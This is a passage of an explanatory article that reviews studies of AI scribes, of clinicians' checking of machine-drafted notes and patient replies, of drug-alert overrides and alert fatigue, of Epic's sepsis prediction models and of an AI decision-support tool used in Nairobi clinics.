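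One Toronto physician described using the half-typed note to catch missed questions during a visit. The physician knows what to ask a patient with a fever and a runny nose, so a note that looked too short was a sign that some questions had been skipped, and the patient was still there to answer them. With a scribe, the physician might not discover the gap until the patient had gone home. While writing the note, a clinician quoted in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* still sometimes has an idea about a patient that "didn't come to me in the moment".

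Reading a finished draft may not prompt the same thoughts as writing one. Brandon Hill, a machine learning scientist, told AAOS Now, an orthopaedic surgeons' magazine, that doctors used to have to pull the case together themselves and are now "merely reviewing". His colleague Peter Schilling, a surgeon, rarely lets trainees use a scribe. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* uses the term "never-skilling" for the risk that trainees who start with AI drafts may never learn skills in which experienced doctors might only get rusty.

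I think this argument applies to some parts of the note but not to most of it. Templates and copying supplied most of the text in the Oregon notes, and inserting a medication list doesn't require reasoning. The thinking is more likely to happen in the history and in the few lines where the doctor writes what she believes is wrong and what to do about it. If so, she could let a scribe draft most of the note and lose little, provided she still wrote those lines herself.

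A scribe can also point out gaps in an assessment. In Dubai, the drafts marked parts of the psychiatric assessment as "not done", and one showed a psychiatrist that nobody had asked about the patient's forensic history. This is a more specific prompt than a note that looks too short. But most of the products in the Toronto study generated the note only after the visit, when it is too late to ask the patient.

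### Weaker recall

Five of the 17 Toronto physicians said they remembered patients less well when they used a scribe. One could previously read last month's note and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but could not do this with the scribe's notes. The physician suspected that taking notes had fixed the visit in memory.

The notes could also be the cause. A long draft in someone else's style is harder to skim, however well the doctor remembers the patient. The difference matters because a better template would fix a badly organised note but would not help a doctor who never formed the memory. Five out of 17 is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is, because memory was not among the standard interview topics that Huang and colleagues list. Some of the other 12 may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

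Weaker memory would make scribes harder to use safely. The doctor in the knee example can correct "right knee pain" only if she remembers that it was the left knee, and typing would have helped her remember.

### What experiments with students found

Education researchers say that notes help in two ways. Writing them helps people remember (the encoding function), and people can read them later instead of relying on memory (the storage function). A scribe takes over most of the encoding and may improve the storage. *Note-taking fosters distance video learning* attributes the encoding effect to the work of selecting, understanding and rephrasing what one hears.

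Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, tested how much of this work AI can take over before people learn less. Thirty students at the University of Michigan watched three short lectures, each with a different kind of help. One version of the software supplied finished, structured notes every minute or two, much as a scribe would. Another offered short summaries, about one every 15 seconds, that students could choose from and arrange. The third gave only a transcript.

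On a test taken without notes, students averaged 10.3 points after using the finished notes, 13.9 after the short summaries and about 11.9 after the transcript. When they could revise their answers using their notes, they still scored lower with the finished notes (12.1) than with the summaries (15.3). So the finished notes did not make up for what the students had failed to take in. Yet the students liked the finished notes best. The experiment did not include note-taking without AI, so it doesn't show how any of the three compares with ordinary note-taking.

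Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, did include ordinary notes. They had 14- and 15-year-olds in English schools study two history texts, and analysed results from 344 of them. Three days later, pupils who had taken notes on one text and used a chatbot for the other remembered more of the text they had taken notes on. With notes, they scored 10.8 out of 20 on factual recall and 4.9 out of 12 on comprehension, compared with 8.8 and 4.0 with the chatbot. Using both was also better than using the chatbot alone, but by less than notes alone. Most pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. Doctors who say a scribe hasn't affected their memory could be misjudging its effect in the same way.

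However, letting a device record doesn't always harm memory. In *Snap & Write*, students remembered less from lecture slides they had photographed, but an earlier study with similar materials found the opposite. In one of the *Snap & Write* experiments, students who took better notes remembered more, but those who simply wrote more did not. This suggests that choosing what to write matters more than the writing itself, although stronger students may just take better notes.

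A doctor also differs from a student in a lecture. She asks the questions, examines the patient and decides what to do, so she has to think hard about the case whether or not she takes notes. Not taking notes should therefore affect her memory less. But she may see 20 patients a day, several with the same complaint, and typing may help her keep them apart. The experiments give good reason to take the five Toronto physicians seriously, but don't show how much doctors forget.

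### The nearest test in medicine

No published trial seems to have measured whether clinicians remember patients less well after using a scribe. *Beyond Time Saved* looked at six evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found that none had measured effects on reasoning.

In the closest test, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026), *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, first-year medical students at Yale examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Then 47 of them received an AI scribe's note on the same visit and revised their own. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading scored the students' assessments almost the same before and after revision, 79.3 and 78.7 out of 100. Scores for the treatment plan fell from 81.9 to 76.6, a drop that could be due to chance.

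This is weak evidence that scribes are harmless, because the students had done their thinking before they saw the scribe's note. A clinician normally sees the draft first. Even so, the scribe's note seems to have worsened one section, the patient's main complaint, where scores fell from 69.1 to 59.6. The scribe had often left out how long the symptoms had lasted, and some students apparently replaced a complete sentence of their own with a shorter one without that fact.

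### Less to hold in mind

The best argument on the other side is that typing gets in the way of thinking. A doctor typing a sentence about a patient's cough has less working memory left to consider its cause. Twelve of the 17 Toronto physicians said that a scribe reduced their cognitive load, and one called it "such a relief" to do a single task at a time. In the Stanford interviews, all 16 comments about mental effort were positive. One psychiatrist in Dubai used the freed attention to ask about past trauma and the patient's personality before the illness, questions a doctor busy typing might have skipped.

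A more detailed note may also make up for a weaker memory of the visit. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians said that the scribe's notes helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have written down themselves. This doesn't contradict the Toronto physicians, because a doctor can remember less without the note and still find more in it, as long as she has time to read it and somebody said the forgotten detail aloud.

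Some of the attention that a scribe frees goes to new work. One Toronto physician had to remember what the scribe had left out and what to delete, and wondered whether it would be possible to recall those corrections at the end of the day. Kashiouris and colleagues measured lower task-load scores with a scribe in emergency departments, but they warn that the effort may move from writing to looking for subtle mistakes. A questionnaire that measures only how demanding the work felt can't distinguish between those two kinds of effort.

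Doctors may be able to do some of the writing without typing everything. The Michigan students learned most when the software gave them pieces to arrange. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* proposes a similar approach for clinics, with the scribe asking the doctor to confirm or refine the key conclusions instead of filling them in. A doctor could go further and write her own two-line assessment before opening the draft, much as the Yale students wrote the whole note first. That would use some of the minute she had saved, but she would have her own view to compare with the draft.

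## Checking text that a machine has drafted

A doctor who types "no known allergies" has usually just heard the patient say so, but when she finds those words in a scribe's draft, she has to decide whether the patient ever said them. Searching the transcript takes time, so she will mostly compare the draft with what she remembers.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement when she reads it, but has to recall a missing one with nothing on the page to remind her. Some of the Toronto physicians suspected that using a scribe had weakened their memory of visits, which would make omissions harder to catch.

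### How drafts go wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. They collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. Some notes left out important information. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice that followed and no diagnosis.

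Other notes contained invented details. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who later relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products recorded what patients had said on the telephone as findings from a physical examination.

Drafts also attach true statements to the wrong person. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had seen a spouse's transplant appear in the patient's history. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy, and the AI scribe added this to the note.

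Misplaced emphasis is harder to call an error, because every sentence in a note can be true while the next reader still gets the wrong idea of why the patient came. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 16-week trial in hospital clinics on Australia's Gold Coast. One doctor said the scribe's note on a visit about several problems had stressed the minor ones.

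### What counts as an error

Published error rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%, largely because researchers count different things. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read out scripts of real visits and then look for mistakes in the drafts. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues graded notes against experts' checklists of what each should contain. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate drafts from their own visits in 2024.

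| Study | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts, two products | Any error a resident found | 70% of drafts had at least one |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits, five products | A checklist item missing or wrong | 26.3% of items |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts of real visits | Any error the treating physician reported | Omissions in 18% of drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% |
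| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, three products | Errors that strict AI reviewers could not dismiss | 31.3% of notes had at least one |

The fall from 70% of drafts in early 2025 to 31% in August 2026 is therefore not evidence that scribes improved. Anderson's average also combines products with very different error rates. A free product got 46% of the items wrong, while the four commercial ones got 17% to 23% wrong.

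The Davis study comes closest to ordinary practice. In 5.3% of drafts, physicians found an error that they rated as a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected. That figure doesn't include errors the physicians missed.

Fox and colleagues found that the share of notes counted as containing errors depended heavily on the standard of review. One AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and two models then rejected any that they could defensibly dismiss. On a sample of 115 notes, this left 27.8% with at least one error. The researchers then told one of the reviewing models instead to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct, and the share rose to 96.5%. Two clinicians checked some of the errors that the strict reviewers had kept and 13 that they had dismissed, and judged all 13 to be genuine. The strict count is therefore probably too low, though people asked to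 check a list of suspected errors may be inclined to agree that they are errors.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts sentences or notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe developer in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If each note has 30 sentences and errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. The share would be lower if errors cluster in a few notes.

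None of these rates means much without a figure for human writers, whose notes also contain mistakes, including old ones copied forward. HealthDay (2026) reports a comparison in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower for quality than notes from 18 people who documented the same five cases. But in the Gold Coast trial, a doctor on the project team compared 18 pairs of notes and scored the AI's slightly higher, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. The first comparison deserves more weight because it used 30 raters, while the Gold Coast doctor was the only rater and knew about the trial.

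Buyers may not give accuracy much weight. When Ontario chose AI scribes for its doctors, the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Each product wrote notes on two simulated recordings. Of the 20 products that the province approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine put made-up information in the notes.

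### Why rare errors get through

Kaiser Permanente, which offers an AI scribe to more than 25,000 staff, calls hallucinations "quite rare" in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*. As a safeguard, a physician reviews each note. Wachter doubts this safeguard, and told the same outlet that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time".

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed about 30%, partly because they gave up sooner. Reading a note is a different task, but a doctor who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts also has good reason to read the next one faster.

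A language model's mistakes are also harder to notice than a garbled word, because its false sentences usually read as smoothly as its true ones. One clinician told TechTarget about a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and whom the scribe wrongly recorded as a vegetarian. The word "vegetarian" would not make a reader suspicious. Kuhn warns that fluent drafts may discourage the scrutiny that would expose such errors. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough "automation bias".

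Anderson and colleagues cite research on earlier speech recognition software in which clinically significant errors remained after both a professional transcriptionist and the physician had reviewed the notes.

Careful reading can't catch a mistake that the reader also believes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which the interpreter made 20 errors. Ten were in translating the patient's words, and one scribe carried eight of those into the note while the other carried all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language hears the same wrong translation, so the note matches her memory of the visit.

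### What an edit rate measures

The Gold Coast trial's summary reports that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification. That figure is a score on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, which Memon and colleagues calculated for 21 pairs of drafts and final notes. It means that the drafts and final notes had roughly 58% of their words in common. It doesn't show how many notes clinicians left unchanged, and they could have edited all 21 notes.

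Word overlap is also a poor measure of how important an edit was. One draft included advice to avoid antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The doctor kept that line and added that the patient should continue taking amoxicillin every day until surgery. Without the addition, another doctor might have stopped a drug that the patient needed. The draft and the edited version still scored 62% for overlap, above the average.

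At Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Physicians' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. Specialty and personal preference explain some of that range. For example, ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors.

A low edit rate can mean that the draft was good or that the physician signed it without reading it. The Davis physicians reported no problem in 68% of the drafts they assessed, so leaving 15% of notes unedited is not in itself careless. A high edit rate doesn't show careful checking either, because a doctor can rewrite half a note to suit her style and still miss a wrong dose. An important correction can also be small, such as changing "right knee" to "left knee". To tell a good draft from a poor check, someone has to compare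 the signed note with what happened in the visit.

The Dutch study of general practice suggests that doctors' edits may not restore everything a scribe leaves out. Van Linschoten and colleagues found that even after doctors had added missing examination findings by hand, the scribe's notes recorded fewer details of symptoms than notes written without it. The doctors may have thought the missing details unimportant, or may not have noticed the omissions.

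Some clinicians doubt that their colleagues check drafted notes. In a Gold Coast survey, 47% of the 43 respondents had seen hallucinations. One doctor there said, "I know that busy doctors don't check things." Another described an unfamiliar passage in a draft and admitted to "just trusting what it wrote down" when they couldn't remember. This doctor added that checking everything could take as long as writing the note.

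### When a better draft is no safer

The number of errors that reach the record depends on how often drafts contain them and what share the doctor catches. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day and 10% of the drafts contain one serious error, for a total of two errors a day. If she catches 70% of them, 0.6 a day reach the record, or three in a five-day week.

Now suppose a new version of the scribe halves the errors to one a day, and she reads less carefully in response, catching only 40% of them. On average, 0.6 errors a day still remain in the record, so her work is easier but the record is no safer.

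| Drafts with a serious error | Errors the doctor catches | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 2% | None | 0.4 |

These figures are illustrative, and no study has measured how a doctor's catch rate changes as her scribe improves. But they show that a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of vigilance. Once fewer than 3% of drafts contain a serious error, this doctor's records would be safer than at the start even if she stopped checking altogether. The risk is greatest between the starting error rate and 3%, when drafts are accurate enough for doctors to trust but still have too many errors to sign unread. The 5.3% that physicians reported at Davis falls in that range, though it comes from a 2024 product.

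An error left in a note can also spread. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted AI-written notes with unsupported diagnoses into old hospital records and had language models summarise the records. The diagnoses passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. The inserted notes were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. But a doctor who reads such a summary would have no memory of the visit to check it against.

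### Errors planted in replies to patients

Some EHRs now use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician can edit, send or discard each draft. In the most direct test of how well clinicians check machine-drafted text, published in April 2025, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 messages with suggested replies, four of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

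According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but only 35% to 45% of the faulty replies went out unedited. So for each faulty draft, two to four physicians in ten changed the wording but left the error in. This is the best evidence that an edited draft has not necessarily been checked.

The physicians knew that no real patient would receive these replies, which may have made them less careful. They also didn't know the patients as a doctor knows her own. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts contained an error, whereas Mass General Brigham researchers in an earlier study judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe to send unedited. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, physicians at work could do worse than those in the experiment. A scribe's draft may be easier to check than a reply, because the doctor was present for the conversation it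 describes.

Drafted replies have not clearly saved time, either. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, found that physicians in San Diego spent 21.8% longer reading messages once they had drafts. Their replies were 17.9% longer, and the time they took to reply did not change significantly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of drafted replies. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, though many felt less burdened.

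Part of the problem is that health professionals have to read drafts that turn out to be useless. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%, but most drafts still went unused.

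The latest evidence, from July 2026, is no more encouraging. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with primary care physicians' own replies in 146,000 conversations. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often ran too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and included inaccurate details. The researchers estimated the editing work from how much the drafts differed from the physicians' replies. This may overstate the work, because a physician might send a draft that she would have worded differently.

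### Loss of skill

Inattention should end when the doctor starts reading carefully again, but a doctor who has lost a skill would still lack it when the software fails. The best-known evidence that AI can erode a medical skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of those performed before the centres introduced the software and 22.4% of those performed afterwards.

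A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It compared two three-month periods, and the patients may have differed between them. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. All the doctors were experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from writing a history and an assessment, the parts of a note that take the most thought. The colonoscopy result therefore isn't evidence that clinicians who use scribes get worse at writing those parts, though it is a reason to check. A hospital could do so by asking regular users to write a few notes unaided each year and having someone score them without knowing who wrote them. No published study of scribes seems to have done this.

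### Aids to checking

Some scribes link each sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript it came from. A doctor who doubts the aspirin allergy can click on that sentence and find that the patient's answer is inaudible. This should make inventions much quicker to confirm, but only if she already doubts the sentence. A link can't help with an omission, because there is no sentence to click on. No trial seems to have measured whether doctors with links catch more errors.

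Marking uncertain passages can help doctors see what to doubt. Where the recording was unclear, the products that Fox and colleagues tested often supplied a definite name, sex or date. A note that said "allergy status unclear from recording" would show the doctor what to check. However, a model can also make mistakes in passages it doesn't mark, and a doctor who gets used to checking the marked ones may read the rest less carefully. How doctors respond to such marks is also untested.

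A second AI model could check the draft before the doctor sees it. Fox and colleagues cite research in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the Fox study, found that AI checkers tend to overlook what a note leaves out. They did better when they took a list of facts and judged one by one whether the note contained each. Even then, they could fail to notice that an allergy was missing from the allergy section if the note mentioned it elsewhere.

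The checker's instructions would matter as much as its ability. In the Fox study, the lenient reviewer found 8.9 errors per note and the strict panel found 1.2. For a doctor with 20 notes a day, those rates would mean about 180 or 24 warnings, and either number could use up much of the time the scribe had saved.

Simpler measures rely on the doctor. Ontario's auditor wants AI scribe software to make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. This would settle who is responsible but can't show that anyone read the note. Kuhn recommends looking for predictable mistakes instead of giving the whole draft the same attention. The Fox findings suggest starting with allergies, drug names and doses, and any examination the doctor doesn't remember doing. Checking straight after the visit should help most with omissions.

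Scribes with cameras could prevent some omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used images of patients' medicines as well as audio from simulated conversations about them. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and only ten of those errors were omissions. In one of the others, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. To find that error, a doctor would have had to keep reading carefully through entries that were about 98% correct.

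## Why clinicians stop noticing alerts

A drafted note doesn't show the doctor where its errors are. An EHR alert does point to a particular problem, but clinicians dismiss most alerts without following the advice in them, which researchers call an override.

Suppose a doctor prescribes a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, for a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Together the drugs can cause serious bleeding, so the pair is on the EHR's list of risky combinations. When she enters the order, the software compares it with the man's medication list, finds the match and opens a warning over the screen. She can cancel the order, or pick a reason such as "will monitor" and carry on. If she has already arranged a blood test, she will probably carry on. The warning appears anyway because the rule matches drugs and takes no account of her plans.

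*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies up to 2019 and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

### Good and bad reasons to override

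In most of the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians also judged whether overrides were appropriate, usually by comparing the doctor's reason for overriding the alert with the patient's chart and guidelines. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending heavily on the type of alert.

In one study, doctors overrode 81% of allergy alerts for outpatients, and reviewers judged 94% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors often override an allergy alert because the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. In another study, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys, and only 29% of those overrides were appropriate. The override rates are nearly equal, but the allergy alerts mostly wasted doctors' time, while the kidney alerts mostly identified prescriptions that needed more thought. Five of the 23 studies looked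 at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

Acceptance rates can also mislead. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later placed the same order again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### Overload or habit

There are two main explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which a doctor gets so many alerts, so few of them useful, that she has no time to find the ones that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as she gets used to seeing it. A hospital should remove useless alerts if the cause is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

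*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Besides drug alerts, these clinicians received reminders when they opened a patient's record, such as a notice that a flu vaccine was due. A typical clinician got about 4,200 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient within the year.

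Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% would accept 14%. The likelihood was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, so a heavy workload alone does not seem to make clinicians reject reminders. The pattern was weaker for drug alerts, perhaps because clinicians already accepted so few that the rate could hardly fall.

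These results fit the overload explanation, but they come from comparing clinicians with one another, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital added one more reminder to everybody's screen. Clinicians with many reminders may also have had sicker patients, for whom a vaccine was not the priority, although the researchers adjusted for how many conditions patients had. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats for that patient. Fatigue could explain this, but a doctor who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder often still has that reason when it reappears.

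Other research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a review and a later study that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. They also cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Removing irrelevant alerts reduces interruptions, but it may not make clinicians much more responsive to the alerts that remain.

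The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders among 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. It probably fell because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders are very few, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become used to alerts before the new ones arrived. In an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Overload therefore has somewhat better support than desensitisation, but desensitisation remains a possible cause.

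### What counts as alert fatigue

People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", but few researchers have defined it precisely enough to measure. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

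Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other causes. By this definition, an alert that doctors have rightly ignored since its first day is a bad alert and isn't evidence of fatigue. If doctors respond appropriately to 70% of alerts in the first months and 50% a year later, fatigue is a possible explanation, provided nothing else has changed.

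Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors made more inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts than of other types, although they did not override those alerts most often. Tired doctors would probably have dismissed every type at a similar rate. These doctors may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. If so, clearer warnings would help more than fewer warnings.

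Nobody has yet tested the proposed measure. It needs a baseline, but many hospitals switched on their alerts more than a decade ago without recording how doctors first responded. With new AI tools, hospitals can record a baseline from the start.

### A warning that doctors could not click away

A hospital could also stop doctors from overriding an alert. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with an alert about prescribing warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together, in a randomised trial of nearly 2,000 clinicians that began in 2006. Doctors in one group had to call the pharmacy before they could prescribe both drugs, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*. The other group saw an ordinary warning that they could easily dismiss.

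The hard stop changed what doctors prescribed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary warnings. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic.

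Accounts differ on whether this harmed anyone. Penn Medicine wrote that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the hard stop "actually hurt people".

Four of the 194 hard stops, or about one in 50, led to a harmful or potentially harmful delay. The difference between the groups suggests that the hard stops also prevented about 85 risky orders that ordinary warnings would have let through. The trial measured prescribing rather than bleeding, so it can't show whether preventing those orders was worth the delays. It does show why software should usually let doctors override a rule, since even a well-founded rule will sometimes be wrong for a particular patient.

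### Why most alarms are false

When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate alert produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for an illness that 20 of them have. The alert goes off for 80% of patients with the illness (its sensitivity) and does not go off for 90% of those without it (its specificity). It therefore goes off for 16 of the 20 patients who have the illness and 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

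A doctor who dismissed all 114 alerts would be correct 86% of the time, but she would miss every patient the alerts could have helped her find.

| Ill patients per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 20 | 80% | 98% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 100 | 80% | 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

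Making the alert detect every ill patient barely changes the share of alarms that are right, because nearly all the alarms are for people who are well. Raising specificity from 90% to 98% helps far more because it removes four-fifths of the false alarms. The share of correct alarms is also much higher when the same 90% alert is used in a ward where one patient in ten has the illness. A hospital therefore can't work out how often its doctors will see a false alarm from a vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity alone.

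### Two versions of a sepsis alert

One example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so hospitals have good reason to tolerate some false alarms. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk from the EHR, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

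Independent tests of that first version were often disappointing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores for how well the model ranked patients ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One possible reason for the weak results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may add little.

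In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most of the patients flagged by the new version still did not have sepsis, though 13% to 26% did, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

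The share of a model's flags that are right depends partly on how common the illness is, as two of the sites show. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model had a specificity of 96%, and 20% of its flags were right. At Oregon Health & Science University, its specificity was only 88%, but 26% of its flags were right, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients there.

These percentages count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the number without making any single alert more accurate.

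The model can still be useful. In the cases it caught, it typically flagged the patient between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. But the study didn't measure how clinicians responded to the alerts or whether fewer patients died. The study may also overstate the model's performance, because its definition of sepsis required antibiotics and a culture, and the alert may have prompted doctors to order them.

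In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one, so their clinicians weren't benefiting from the better model.

### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Language models can check a much wider range of decisions than a drug rule or a sepsis score. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of one such tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

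The first version of Penda's tool gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, automatically checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a box that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her decision.

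Penda had to work hard to keep red alerts rare. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered them too often. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In another test, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of a half-written note, which produced more red alerts. The green tick reduced strain, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Late advice also caused problems, because it was awkward for clinicians to take back a plan they had already explained to the patient.

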